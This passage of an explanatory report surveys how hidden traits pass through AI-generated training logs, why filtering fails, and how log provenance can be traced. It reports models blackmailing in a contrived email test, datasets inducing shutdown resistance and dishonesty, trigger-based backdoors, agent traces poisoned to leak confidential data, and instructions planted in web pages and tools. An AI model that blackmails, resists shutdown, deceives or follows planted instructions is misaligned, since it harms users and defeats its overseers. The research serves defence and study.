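Here α scales the change, and the rank r sets how thin the matrices are. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a preference for wolves appeared in 1.0% of a Qwen student's answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank 512 result is close to the original model's 8.9%. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, removed the effect. Blank and colleagues also failed to produce it with full fine-tuning in three models.

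"Artifact" is probably too strong a word, because Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also note that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders don't know which method produced the original GPT-4.1 results. Still, on present evidence, a company that fully fine-tunes a large model faces less risk than one that uses LoRA.

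Even with LoRA, the trait can depend on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The 50.4% figure comes from a student that Nief and colleagues trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt. The figure fell to 12.9% when they tested the student with an empty one.

### More data makes the trait clearer

Model trainers usually expect a larger dataset to dilute oddities. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found the reverse when every example comes from the same altered teacher. They instructed a teacher to be evil, had it write data unrelated to that instruction, and trained students on different amounts. On 300 test questions, the students gave unsafe answers at these rates:

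| Training data | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Control, from an ordinary teacher | 2.0% |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% |

Language models judged the answers, and human judges gave slightly higher rates throughout.

The trait also became more specific with more data. With little data, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. At 1,000 examples, the teacher's preferred animal stood out above all the alternatives for only 2 of 16 animals, while at 40,000 it did so for 14. Repeating the same examples didn't have this effect. When the researchers kept the total at 60,000 training rows, the trait grew with the number of different examples.

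A buyer who tests a sample before paying for a whole collection can underestimate a hidden trait. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, someone who trained on a quarter of the 40,000 examples would have measured an unsafe rate less than a third of the one the full set produced. If a teacher model had a preference for an obscure animal, its student might show no recognisable sign of it.

Harmless-looking data can also pass on useful abilities. Dong and colleagues found that student models got better at maths after training on number lists from a teacher model that had been trained on maths problems. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a learned task transferred through data even after the researchers had filtered out the task's vocabulary, but only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Training on the teacher's text alone failed, and logs normally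 contain only text.

### What happens over several generations

A model trained on one company's logs may produce logs that another company buys. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a trait survives such a chain in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy on lists of numbers generated by the first. They trained another fresh copy on the second model's lists, and continued this way to the tenth generation.

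The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original Qwen never did in 300 answers. After the big drop at the first step, the rate therefore fell by an average of about 10% of its value per generation:

55.6% × 0.9⁹ ≈ 21.5%

The decline slowed towards the end, and ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear. The figures come from three chains. The researchers chose two of them because their teachers wrote plenty of usable number lists, so an average chain might lose the trait sooner.

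When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction. When the researchers added that shift to an untouched copy of Qwen, again without the system prompt, the copy mentioned owls. A buyer could therefore test a model, find nothing wrong, and see the trait appear later under different instructions.

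The trait weakened in these chains. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, looked for cases where it would grow. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck, and trained each new model on its predecessor's ordinary writing without filtering the trait out. With supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chats, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. Amplification usually made the writing worse, and one model with the luck trait ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

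Traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model instead of restarting from the original, each time rewarding it for answers like its most recent ones. A provider that continually updates a model on its users' approval is in a somewhat similar position if users consistently prefer each new version's style, but someone who fine-tunes a fresh model on purchased logs is not.

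Passing on a hidden trait is different from model collapse, the loss of variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on other models' outputs. Collapse happens because each generation trains on only a sample of what the previous one could produce. If a model gives an unusual answer once in 1,000 times, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000), and the next model is then unlikely to produce it. Over many generations, the rare answers vanish and the common ones take over. A hidden trait is a particular preference that the student gains, and it can appear after a single generation without making the student's writing less varied. The remedies also differ. Vo and colleagues note that mixing in human-written data helps to prevent collapse, but they leave open whether a trait survives when a student learns from many sources.

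### Which buyers of logs are exposed

The strongest effects occur when researchers have deliberately altered the teacher and the student started as the same model. A laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's logs meets neither condition, because Anthropic has not deliberately given Claude a trait such as a love of owls, and the laboratory's model has different starting weights. Its model will copy habits that are visible in the text, such as Claude's phrasing or its approach to bugs, and Google DeepMind has tested how hard those are to filter out. Patterns that affect only models closely related to Claude should matter much less to the laboratory.

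Providers are more exposed because a company that trains its next model on conversations with the current one may well start both models from the same earlier version, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues warn in the *Nature* paper that a model that becomes misaligned at any point in development could pass the misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates.

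The condition also holds when many companies fine-tune the same open model. Suppose a moderation company fine-tunes Llama to remove spam accounts. This is much like the training that Dang and colleagues gave their teacher model, although the company means no harm. The company later sells traces of its agent doing routine office work, after removing every trace that mentions deletion. A buyer also fine-tuning Llama, probably with LoRA because it takes less compute, would be repeating the experiment. A buyer fine-tuning Qwen would face a smaller and less certain risk, as in the Llama-to-Qwen test.

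Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science how someone could pass on a hidden trait deliberately. An attacker could fine-tune an open model to have a hidden malicious goal, use it to generate data that other people will find useful, and publish the data. If someone else trained the same open model on that data, their copy might acquire the goal. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. But public collections of agent traces accept uploads from strangers, and a reviewer looking for passwords or bad code would have no reason to reject this data.

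A buyer has to know which model the teacher started from to judge the risk, and this is often unclear from the product name. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, for example, so Composer's logs are a closer match for another company's version of Kimi than a buyer would guess from the name. Resellers make this worse. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who bought its logs to train a Qwen2.5-7B model would assume the teacher was unrelated, but the two models might share a starting point.

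## Google DeepMind's attempt to filter out a model's quirks

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that deleting the examples that show an unwanted habit from a set of logs often fails to stop a model trained on the rest from learning it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) also reported that replacing the answers in those examples with another model's worked much better.

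The team had already traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini that had not undergone reinforcement learning and found them very similar to the released versions. One of the tests used 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio. The team does not claim the finding holds for other companies' models.

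### Three habits and four teachers

The filtering study looked at three habits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning. The first was doubting the date. The team gave the model 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026, and counted how often it expressed disbelief, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026. The second was blackmail. The team adapted a contrived test from Anthropic in which a model handling a company's email discovers an affair it could use as leverage. The third was negative emotion. The tester repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a second model rated the emotion in the replies from 0 to 10.

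To find out where these habits came from, the team fine-tuned four copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different answers to the same 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. One copy was trained on Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three were each trained on answers from a single model: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 or Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Because the prompts were the same, any large difference between the four fine-tuned models had to come from the answers.

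How often a student model doubted the date or resorted to blackmail varied with its teacher model. Flash kept both habits when it trained on Gemini's answers but not when it trained on Olmo's data. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the students' scores loosely rose and fell with their teachers', though the students doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often than their teachers did.

Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts to Olmo's. After that, it made little difference which teacher had written the answers. Pretraining also seems to matter, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Flash after training on Olmo's data.

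Olmo is a poor comparison for blackmail because it almost never noticed the opportunity and was probably not capable enough to take it. But Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to take it.

### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team next guessed which examples might be responsible. A model marked 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where either answer involved role-play. The team then deleted one of these groups, or replaced its answers, before training each new student.

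The table shows the results for the date prompts, beside an invented example of how they could arise. Suppose that a student relies mostly on the date examples it has seen, and a little on the general character of the other answers:

rate of doubt = 0.9 × rate suggested by date examples + 0.1 × rate suggested by the rest

If it has seen no date examples, it relies entirely on the other examples. Suppose that all of Gemini's answers suggest doubting the date half the time, and Olmo's never do.

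| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Did the student doubt the date? | Invented rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes | 50% |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost as before | 50% |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No | 5% |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes | 45% |
| Deleted | Olmo's | No | 0% |

Deleting the date prompts removes the strongest examples of doubt, but it also removes every example of how to handle a date, so the student relies on everything else it has learned from Gemini. Olmo's answers give the student examples of a different way to handle dates.

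Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 role-play prompts. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that student models pick up this readiness. But role-play cannot be the only source, because Gemini's answers to 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data, also raised the blackmail rate when all the other answers came from Olmo. Apart from the date prompts, no group of prompts the team tried affected date doubt more than its size would predict.

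An informal replication with other models gave exact figures. Google's open model Gemma 4, which blackmailed in nearly every run of a similar test, answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. Training on the answers raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those 844 prompts with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed 2% of the time, lowered the rate to 8.7%. The habit does not always transfer, since the base version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers.

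The replication also tested Chinese censorship. Qwen3.5-9B actively denied documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen about 44% of the time. A filter found only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese topics among its answers to the 20,000 prompts. A small Llama model trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China to the training data cut this to about 5% when the questions came with honest answers from another Gemma model, but raised it to 48% when they came with Qwen's answers.

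### Why deletion fails

Google DeepMind began with seven possible explanations and could rule out several. Doubting the date and blackmailing are not fixed during pretraining, because training on Olmo's answers prevented both. The prompts alone cannot be the cause of these two behaviors either, since students trained on the same prompts behaved differently. Something in Gemini's usual fine-tuning data encourages negative emotion, but the team did not establish whether it was the prompts, the answers or both.

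The team also argues against subliminal learning as the explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Kimi and GLM are stronger evidence because other companies built them. This evidence does not rule out the weaker transfer that Tang and colleagues found between unrelated models. But prompts that mentioned dates mattered most for date doubt, so the trait did not depend on unrelated data alone.

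The three habits did not move together, as they should have if Flash had learned from the answers to identify as Gemini and then copied descriptions of Gemini from its pretraining data. The replication tested this explanation more directly, using a Qwen model that had picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the Qwen model from identifying as Gemma, but it still expressed just as much negative emotion.

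That student also complicates the original finding, because its negative emotion did come from the teacher. A control student that learned from Llama showed less of it. Gemma 3 expresses an unusual amount of negative emotion, which may make the effect easier to detect.

Two explanations remain. The filter may miss mild examples that are enough to teach the stronger behaviour. Or the answers as a whole may train the student model towards a general character that includes the unwanted habit. In the replication, a stricter filter deleted 1,988 emotional answers instead of 1,011, but lowered the average emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. This could mean that even milder examples remained, or that the examples were never the main cause. The original study's results slightly support the second explanation, because doubt about the date grew steadily as the team randomly swapped in more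 of Gemini's answers.

In a companion study, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits. They scored every example with several methods, including a language model that read each one, then deleted the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for the habit. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained any version of "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the highest-scoring 10% did not make the model say it less.

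Most of the habits also appeared in models trained only on coding problems, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out an assistant character that Olmo had already learned. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which coding problems did not teach and which deleting the right examples reduced.

### Is replacement better, or only more good data?

When a trainer replaces a bad answer, the student loses a bad example and gains a good one. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tried to separate these two effects. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of ordinary chat and bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Epifano then either deleted a fixed part of the bad advice or had another model correct it, and trained three students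 on each version.

| Treatment of the bad advice | Bad advice left in the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 42.9% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25.0% | 14.1% |

Correcting a row of bad advice reduces the share of bad advice in the dataset more than deleting the row does, because the dataset stays the same size. But this reduction cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods' results. Deleting half the bad advice left a smaller share of it in the data than correcting a quarter did, yet the students trained after deletion gave more misaligned answers.

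Some of the benefit came from adding good medical advice. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad rows and added the same number of good answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and correction. Rewording bad answers while keeping the bad advice showed no clear benefit.

Rosser and Lee found a counterexample when they removed all the bold formatting from their training data and the model still used bold as often as before. A reader who quickly tried to repeat this found that unbolding the right documents did help, so the result is uncertain. If it holds, changing the examples does not help much when a model already has the habit before fine-tuning.

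### Models that call themselves Claude

A student model can also learn its teacher's name from answers that never mention it. A July 2026 study of model identity collected several commercial models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every example that named a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. It then asked each student model 22 questions, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

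The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same questions. It called itself GPT 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after training on human answers. The 45.5% rate shows that the model had a strong tendency to identify as GPT even without GPT-4o's answers.

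According to the study, this happens because base models were trained on a great deal of text by and about chatbots. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Older collections also include conversations in which Claude describes itself. A base model can therefore learn what Claude's writing looks like and that its author is called Claude, and fine-tuning on similar writing then leads the model to use that name. Two other results fit this explanation. The effect was generally larger in base models with more recent pretraining data, and students tended to name older, more widely discussed versions of their teacher. For example, one student of Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

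To test whether the identity was transmitted through style, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech ("Brazil have Rio de Janeiro") without formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 points of its original 66-point increase, so the answers' content apparently mattered too for that model.

These results come from one training run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance, though a jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is hard to attribute to chance. The effect varied widely. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 barely changed what OLMo-3-32B called itself. Among models already trained as assistants, Nvidia's Nemotron hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3.5 changed the most. A student that takes on its teacher's name does not necessarily take on its opinions.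 A Qwen student that often called itself Claude kept Qwen's positions on China.

An identity may also spread without the student recognising a familiar style. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, had it write data unrelated to identity, and removed all the names. A Gemma student trained on enough of this data ranked the assigned identity above the alternatives in all four cases, though Claude and GPT took 100,000 examples. Such restricted data gives a Qwen model little chance to imitate Claude's style, so the student must have picked up some other signal.

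### Choosing what to replace, and with what

Suppose a company buys 10,000 conversations and finds that a model trained on them expresses doubt about the date. It could keep the users' prompts and have another model write new answers to the ones that mention dates. That other model would need to be free of the habit, because the trained model will tend to pick up the habits of the model that writes the answers. If the model writing the answers is commercial, its terms may also forbid using its answers for training.

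Replacement answers should be independent of the originals. *Imprinting* trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in workplace dilemmas and another to avoid it. Other models then paraphrased the two copies' correct answers to science and reasoning questions, but students trained on the paraphrases still leaned towards their original teacher's attitude. This held for all three paraphrasing models and all three student models. Students did avoid harm more when the unmodified Qwen's answers replaced those of the harm-accepting teacher. The caveman test shows that a drastic rewrite can sometimes work, but the buyer's chatbot would then talk like a caveman.

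Mixing logs from several models is simpler, because the buyer need not know which prompts matter. For date doubt, Google DeepMind found that the rate in a random mixture was close to

g × rate with Gemini's answers + (1 − g) × rate with Olmo's answers

where g is the share of answers that came from Gemini. If Gemini's answers alone produced doubt 40% of the time and Olmo's never did, a mixture with a quarter from Gemini would give about 10%. Blackmail needed fewer of Gemini's answers than this formula predicts, so a buyer can't assume that a small share of bad logs is harmless.

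Targeted replacement is more efficient, but the buyer has to guess which examples cause the unwanted behaviour, and few people would look for the cause of blackmail in role-play. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how hard such guesses are. They used automated searches to build thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%. The searches favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so people should do better with typical logs. But such side effects also arise by accident. Ye and colleagues note that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

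A buyer who has already trained on bad data may be able to repair the model. Epifano briefly trained misaligned student models on corrected medical advice, which cut the share of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same amount of training on ordinary chat cut it to 14.9%. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original ones, so the buyer would not need to find the bad examples. Epifano did not test whether the repair lasts.

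All this evidence comes from small experiments. Google DeepMind calls its results preliminary, and it used 10,000 prompts, far fewer than a company would use to train a commercial model. Epifano trained only a tiny part of each model. Across the studies, deleting some of the suspect examples often did little. The evidence for replacing them is weaker, because replacement worked only partly in several tests and may have failed for bold text. The studies also mostly cover single answers, which are cheap to replace, at about $3 for 20,000 in one part of the replication. A new agent trace requires a working copy of the original task, which most recorded sessions lack.

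Before deciding, a buyer can test the logs by training one small model on the answers it bought and another on a different model's answers to the same prompts, then comparing the two models' behaviour. In the replication, training cost about $30 a run. The test would catch only habits that the buyer thinks to look for, and Dong and colleagues' work suggests that a small trial can miss some that appear in the full dataset.

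Deletion can still work when the bad examples come from a single, distinctive source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model that read the data found 97.3% of the bad advice, and deleting what it flagged brought the rate to zero. Deleting everything labelled as coming from the financial dataset did the same. A buyer who knows which seller supplied a bad batch can likewise throw out the whole batch without working out which examples did the harm.

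## Tracing where a set of logs came from

A buyer can't remove a bad seller's logs without knowing which logs came from that seller, and public datasets often leave this unclear. For example, Glint Research, which publishes datasets on Hugging Face, presents its Fable-5-traces collection as coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A buyer would want to know which model gave the answers, who took part, whether they agreed to publication, and whether anyone has altered the text.

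A page for the collection describes it as the raw logs that the publishers could get before the model became unavailable. It doesn't say whose sessions they were or whether those people agreed. Someone who prepared the data for fine-tuning judged that it was mostly one developer's work over about a week. *Glint Research*, CompactAI's request to a user who had uploaded a copy, describes the original as 4,665 rows under the AGPL-3.0 licence. The licence can cover only what the publishers had the right to license, which may not include Claude's answers or other people's code.

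The model's reasoning is the most doubtful part of a log. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the API omits the reasoning text by default for some recent models, such as Opus 4.7, and developers who ask for it get a summary written by a different model. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a blog post, describes session files that contained a 600-character encrypted tag and no reasoning text. Two other collections of Fable 5 sessions also lack reasoning text. Fable-5-traces contains readable reasoning, but Glint Research reportedly added it, and people who reuse the data can't be sure whether Fable wrote it.

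### What documentation can settle

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet that answers standard questions about who collected the data, how, and with whose consent. Hugging Face's dataset cards serve a similar purpose. Documentation is the most direct way to record consent, but publishers can leave questions blank or answer them wrongly. The Data Provenance Initiative, which audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time and had licence error rates above 50%.

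Publishers can list a file's hash so that others can check whether a copy is identical to the original. CompactAI showed that the uploaded copy was identical to Glint's original by matching their SHA-256 hashes. The match rules out changes made after Glint published the file, but not changes made before. This check works only for exact copies. The version prepared for fine-tuning was reformatted, and duplicates and some secrets were removed, so its hash would not match even if all the remaining text were genuine.

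CompactAI asked the uploader to delete the copy or credit Glint Research. The request doesn't mention the people in the sessions.

### Records signed when the model answers

A provider could settle more of these questions by signing each answer when it sends it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes how to add such signatures to existing APIs. The provider computes one hash of the user's request and another of the model's answer, then signs the pair with a private key. Anyone who has the log can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the provider's public key. If someone has changed a word in the request or the answer, the hashes no longer match.

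Guan tested the system on one computer with a simulated provider. All 100 measured runs passed verification, and the median time for the checks ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of record. The cryptography therefore takes little computing time, but the test did not measure what it would cost a provider to run the system for millions of users.

A reseller that substitutes another model for Claude could sign the result with its own key, so the buyer needs a signature made with Anthropic's key. Even then, the buyer has to trust Anthropic about which model it ran. Redacting a log can also make it fail the signature check. Under Guan's scheme, a trusted intermediary that redacts an answer before delivery can vouch for the change with a signature. A developer who deletes a password after delivery has no such signature, so the check can't distinguish the edited log from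 a forged one.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, extend signing to whole conversations. They link each exchange to the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, promptᵢ, answerᵢ, metadataᵢ)

Here H is a hash function. Each hash depends on the previous one, so removing or reordering an exchange changes all the hashes that follow. The user and the provider both sign a value that covers every conversation in the account. For 21 KB of text, the extra data increases storage by 0.9%. A user can also share part of a conversation with both signatures attached, which would show a buyer that the account holder approved sharing that part, though not for what purpose.

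Claude's API attaches a "signature" to the model's reasoning. When a developer sends the reasoning back, Anthropic uses the signature to check that Claude wrote it. But as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), this field isn't a true digital signature and isn't tied to the conversation it came from, so it doesn't show that the rest of a log is genuine.

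Signing also has to happen when the model answers. For old sessions like those in Fable-5-traces, only Anthropic could confirm the text, and only if it still had its own copies.

### Watermarks in the answers

A provider can also hide evidence of origin in the model's choice of words. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes statistical watermarks, which make some words slightly more likely, from keyed sampling, which uses a secret key to guide the random choices between words and changes the text little or not at all.

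In a statistical scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the key and the preceding text divide the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favours the green ones. To test a passage of T tokens, the provider counts the green ones, G, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of tokens that would be green by chance. Suppose that γ is one half and a 200-token answer contains 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100. Then z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 unmarked answers. If a paraphrase removes half of the excess, leaving 115 green tokens, z falls to 2.1, which would happen about once in 60. But 2,000 tokens with the same proportion of green would give 6.7, so a long log can survive rewriting that hides the watermark in a short one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people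 had paraphrased the text, they needed 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

Google has used a watermark called SynthID in Gemini. It reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally in a live test of nearly 20 million responses. Code is harder to watermark than prose because the model often has only one sensible next token, so watermarking works less well for agent traces that contain code.

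Watermarks can also be misleading. Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn enough about several leading schemes for under $50 to remove or forge the watermark, with an average success rate above 80%. A forger could therefore make a cheap model's answers look as if they came from an expensive one.

A buyer usually can't test logs for a watermark without the provider's key. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes RoSeMary, a system that lets a model's owner prove that code carries the owner's watermark without revealing it. The proof takes less than a second to produce and check. Using RoSeMary on Fable-5-traces would still require Anthropic's cooperation, and would work only if Anthropic had watermarked Fable's answers.

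### Guessing the model from its style

Researchers can use statistical tests of authorship without the provider's help. They collect answers from several known models, train a classifier to tell them apart, and run it on the unknown text. Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that distinguished between ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the signal remained when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the answers.

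Tracing the source of Fable-5-traces requires telling one version of Claude from another, which is probably harder than telling Claude from Gemini. Glint Research's *Trace Intake* attempts this. It invites people to export their sessions with six Claude models, scores each session against all six, files it under the model it matches and discards sessions that match none. The page gives no accuracy figures. If Glint developed the scorers on sessions that other people had labelled, the scorers may have learned those people's labelling mistakes.

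The reliability of an accepted log also depends on what share of the seller's logs are genuine. Suppose a test accepts 97% of genuine Claude sessions and 3% of others. If 90% of a seller's sessions are genuine, only 0.3% of those that pass will be fake, but if only 10% are genuine, 22% of those that pass will be fake. Fake sessions from a model trained to imitate Claude would pass more often than other fakes.

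The methods answer different questions about a log:

| Method | Which model answered | Who took part | Whether they agreed | Whether the text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Publisher's word | Publisher's word | Publisher's word | Hash reveals changes after publication |
| Provider's signature | Provider's word, in a form others can check | Account, if the record includes it | Only if the user also signs | Reveals any change to signed text |
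| Watermark | Good evidence, if the provider used one | No evidence | No evidence | Fades as people rewrite the text |
| Style test | Likely match from a fixed list | No evidence | No evidence | Little evidence |

### Showing that a model learned from particular logs

A laboratory may suspect that a rival trained on its logs but have only the finished model to examine. The simplest test is to ask the model its name, but the answer is weak evidence, because one model in the identity study often called itself GPT even after training on answers written by people.

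Watermarks offer a better test because a student model trained on watermarked text comes to slightly prefer "green" tokens, the ones the watermark favors. Someone with the watermark's key can have the student predict the next token in many passages and count how often it picks a green one. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this preference even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked (p < 0.00001). They had access to the student's weights, which a rival with a closed model would not provide.

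Pan and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing the text before training could remove the inherited watermark. Even when the watermark is present, it doesn't show how the rival got the text, which it could have bought from a reseller or found on a public website.

Much less text can be enough to leave traces of a teacher in a student if both started as the same model. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, trained a small Qwen model to write better code, then had it choose between two ordinary words in thousands of passages unrelated to code. They picked passages where the original Qwen was almost evenly split, so that even a slight effect of the coding training could change the choice.

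A fresh copy of Qwen trained on 5,664 of these one-word answers solved 51.2% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 45.9% for copies trained on the same words paired with the wrong passages. The answers contain no code, and because each is a choice between two words, it carries at most one bit of information, or about 700 bytes in total. The signal was specific to the teacher, so questions like these might help identify which of several related models a student had learned from.

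Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for an inherited trait in the weights without knowing what the trait is. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives an update, Δⱼ. A hidden trait should contribute about equally to every update, while a skill such as coding contributes a lot to some and little to others. The average update, Δ̄, mostly reflects the skills because they are larger, so the method also takes account of how much each contribution varies:

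û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here û is the estimated direction of the trait, and S measures how the updates differ from their average. Suppose three updates contain 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units of a preference for owls, and 2, 6 and 10 units of coding skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so coding dominates the average update. But the variances are 0.02 and 10.67. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for owls and 0.56 for coding.

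The researchers amplify the direction in the model to find out what it represents, and the model then brings up the trait in unrelated conversations. They can also subtract the direction to suppress the trait. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven kinds of task, they identified the teachers' favourite animals and suppressed the preferences with almost no effect on task performance.

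The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to judge the result. It also needs the weights and several datasets from the same teacher, which makes it more useful to a buyer testing its own purchases than to a laboratory investigating a rival. A buyer who discovers a trait this way, such as a love of owls, still doesn't know which teacher it came from.

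### Why good quality is not enough

Someone may also have tampered with the logs. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour, often one that appears only after a trigger phrase. A buyer who tests the model without that phrase won't see the behaviour.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small number of documents can train a hidden behaviour into a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training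 tokens. Adding more clean data may therefore offer little protection. However, gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a subtler one or for a much larger model.

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on agent traces. Poisoning 2% of the traces used for fine-tuning made an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. Two models designed to catch unsafe behaviour failed to detect the attack, as did a check of the agent's weights. In a collection the size of Fable-5-traces, 2% would be 93 rows.

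A provider's signature would not necessarily protect a buyer from poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned traces indirectly, by placing malicious instructions in web pages and tools that an agent used while producing the traces. If Claude followed such instructions, Anthropic could sign an accurate record of a poisoned session. The buyer would need to know who ran the session and what the agent had access to, and be able to remove everything else from the same source.

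### Proving the origin without naming the user

A record that proves where a log came from can also expose the person who made the log. In Xing and colleagues' system, each user has one signing identity across all devices, so the signature would link a person's logs even if every name were removed, as the hashed identifiers did in the marketing database.

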